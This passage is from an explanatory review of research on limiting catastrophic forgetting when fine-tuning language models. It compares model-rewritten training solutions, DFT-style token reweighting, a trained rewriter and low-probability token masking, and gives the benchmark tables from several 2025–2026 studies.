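2. If every attempt fails, the model reads the expert solution and tries ten more times to solve the problem in its own way. Again, a correct attempt replaces the original.
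3. If those attempts fail too, the expert solution stays.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% of the final solutions came from the first step, 24% from the second and 16% from the experts. The unaided solutions were much more probable under the model than the expert solutions they replaced, with an average log-probability of −83 instead of −184. The solutions that the model put in its own words after reading an expert's were only slightly more probable than the originals (−259 instead of −281).

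Zhao and colleagues also weighted the tokens during training. An exact importance weight requires the probability that the expert would have written each token. Nobody knows this probability, so they set it to 1, which makes the weight equal to the model's own probability $p$ for the token. An earlier method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), uses the same weight. This weight never exceeds 1, so it can't grow very large like the weights in the diagram example, but it reduces the influence of tokens to which the model gives a low probability. DFT multiplies the usual gradient factor of $1-p$ by $p$, so at a probability of 0.01 the factor falls from 0.99 to about 0.01.

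The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 11.4% |
| Rewritten solutions | 30.3% | 19.1% |
| DFT weights | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| Both | 42.0% | 24.1% |

Reweighting alone beat rewriting alone in both models, and combining them worked best. Rewriting added much less to DFT in Llama than in Qwen. The tests sampled answers at random from the model's full distribution, so a model could score higher by becoming more confident in its usual answer. Both methods probably have that effect, and their advantage might be smaller if the model always gave its most probable answer. The benchmarks cover only maths, so they don't show which method preserved more of the models' other abilities.

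### A model trained to rewrite

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, measured forgetting directly. They argue that earlier rewriting methods aim at the wrong target. A model shown a reference solution and told to rephrase it produces text that is natural in that situation. After fine-tuning, the model will see only the question, and the same text may be unnatural there.

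They therefore used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a rewriter, which is a LoRA adapter on top of the original model. A rewrite receives a reward only if its final answer is correct and a judge model accepts the reasoning. The reward is larger if the original model assigns the rewrite a high probability given the question alone, and if the rewrite differs from other correct rewrites of the same solution. When the trained rewriter fails on a problem, the expert solution stays in the data.

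The table compares results after training on 50,000 maths problems. Each cell gives average accuracy in maths, then on general tests without maths questions. In prompted rephrasing, the model rewrites every solution according to a fixed instruction.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.4 / 27.3 | 18.9 / 45.2 | 10.6 / 40.5 |
| Expert solutions | 15.4 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 37.3 | 16.4 / 32.8 |
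| Prompted rephrasing | 13.8 / 23.8 | 19.8 / 40.3 | 13.8 / 35.4 |
| Procedure of Zhao and colleagues | 12.9 / 24.4 | 20.3 / 40.4 | 14.6 / 34.4 |
| Trained rewriter | 15.1 / 25.9 | 21.1 / 43.2 | 16.5 / 37.6 |

The trained rewriter kept most of the gain in maths and reduced the loss on the general tests by 60–75%. Part of its lead over the other rewriting methods could come from its higher success rate. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 75% of its rewrites passed the checks, compared with 66–67% for the others, so the other methods left more expert solutions in their datasets.

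A more controlled comparison removed only the reward for probable text. The success rate stayed at 75%, but the score on the general tests fell from 43.1% to 39.4%. This is good evidence that text closer to the model's own style causes less forgetting. But removing only the reward for variety also lowered the score, to 40.9%, so the rewrites need to be varied as well as probable.

### A direct comparison of the two levers

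*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison on forgetting. The team fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on MBPP or on MATH, a set of competition problems, using four versions of the solutions. The first was the original text. The second consisted of correct solutions chosen from up to 32 that the model wrote for each problem. The third was the model's rephrasing of the original. The fourth was the original text with a weight of 0 on every token with a probability below 0.4, which masked 20–24% of the tokens.

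The table gives relative changes in per cent, first for abilities outside the training task and then for the task itself.

| Model and task | Original | Own solutions | Rephrased | Unlikely tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −38 / −22 | −8 / +6 | −3 / −5 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −37 / −23 | −2 / +9 | −14 / −29 | −3 / +8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −35 / −2 | +3 / +2 | −5 / −10 | 0 / +3 |
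| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14 / −18 | 0 / +10 | −1 / +5 | 0 / +6 |

Masking prevented forgetting about as well as training on the model's own solutions did. Masking took 5 to 8 minutes of graphics processor time, whereas generating and checking the solutions took from 12 hours to more than two days. Training on the model's own solutions improved performance on the training task more in three of the four cases. Rephrasing often made the model worse at that task. Wu and colleagues removed rephrased solutions with a wrong final answer but did not check the reasoning.

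Training on the original solutions made both models worse even at the target task, so those solutions were an unusually poor starting point. Much of the benefit in every other column may come from avoiding that damage. After masked training on MBPP, Gemma scored the same as before on the task and almost the same on everything else, which suggests that it learned very little.

Both Wu and colleagues' masking and Sanyal and colleagues' weights limit forgetting by giving little or no weight to text that has a low probability under the model. This is a problem when that text is what the developer wants the model to learn. A model that always invents answers gives a very low probability to the opening of "I can't give a reliable answer", so masking would remove the words that start an abstention. *InfoSFT* (2026) tries to reduce this trade-off by giving the most weight to tokens of middling probability,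 and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting in maths, code and reasoning. But teaching a model a response it would almost never give still requires training it on low-probability tokens.

### Who should write the replacement

If a developer does need new responses, these experiments suggest letting the model write them itself where possible. Wu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on MBPP solutions from several other models, including GPT-4o. The lower the probability Llama assigned to the solutions, the more of its other abilities it tended to lose. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on completions it generated during training, using a copy of the model that had seen a demonstration as the teacher (*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reports that their work reduced forgetting. Adding the model's own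 text to the training data without replacing any of it can also help. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that text generated by the model prevented forgetting as well as the original pretraining data did.

The evidence comes mostly from maths and code, where a program can check the answer, and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. For abstentions and refusals, none of these studies compares the model's own wording with a stock template or another model's wording. Luo and colleagues replaced 2.5% of the responses with generic refusals, and this had little effect on general ability in the one model they checked, so a template need not do much damage at that proportion.

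To teach abstention, a developer could ask the model to answer each selected question under a system prompt that tells it to admit what it doesn't know, then train it on those responses without the prompt. By Wang and colleagues' argument, it would make sense to generate several responses to each question and choose a varied set from those to which the model assigns the highest probability without the prompt. Someone would still have to check the content, because *RAFT* (2026) warns that a model's rewrites can drift from the original meaning. The model's own text can also contain habits the developer wants to remove, such as the doubts about the date in Gemini's responses.
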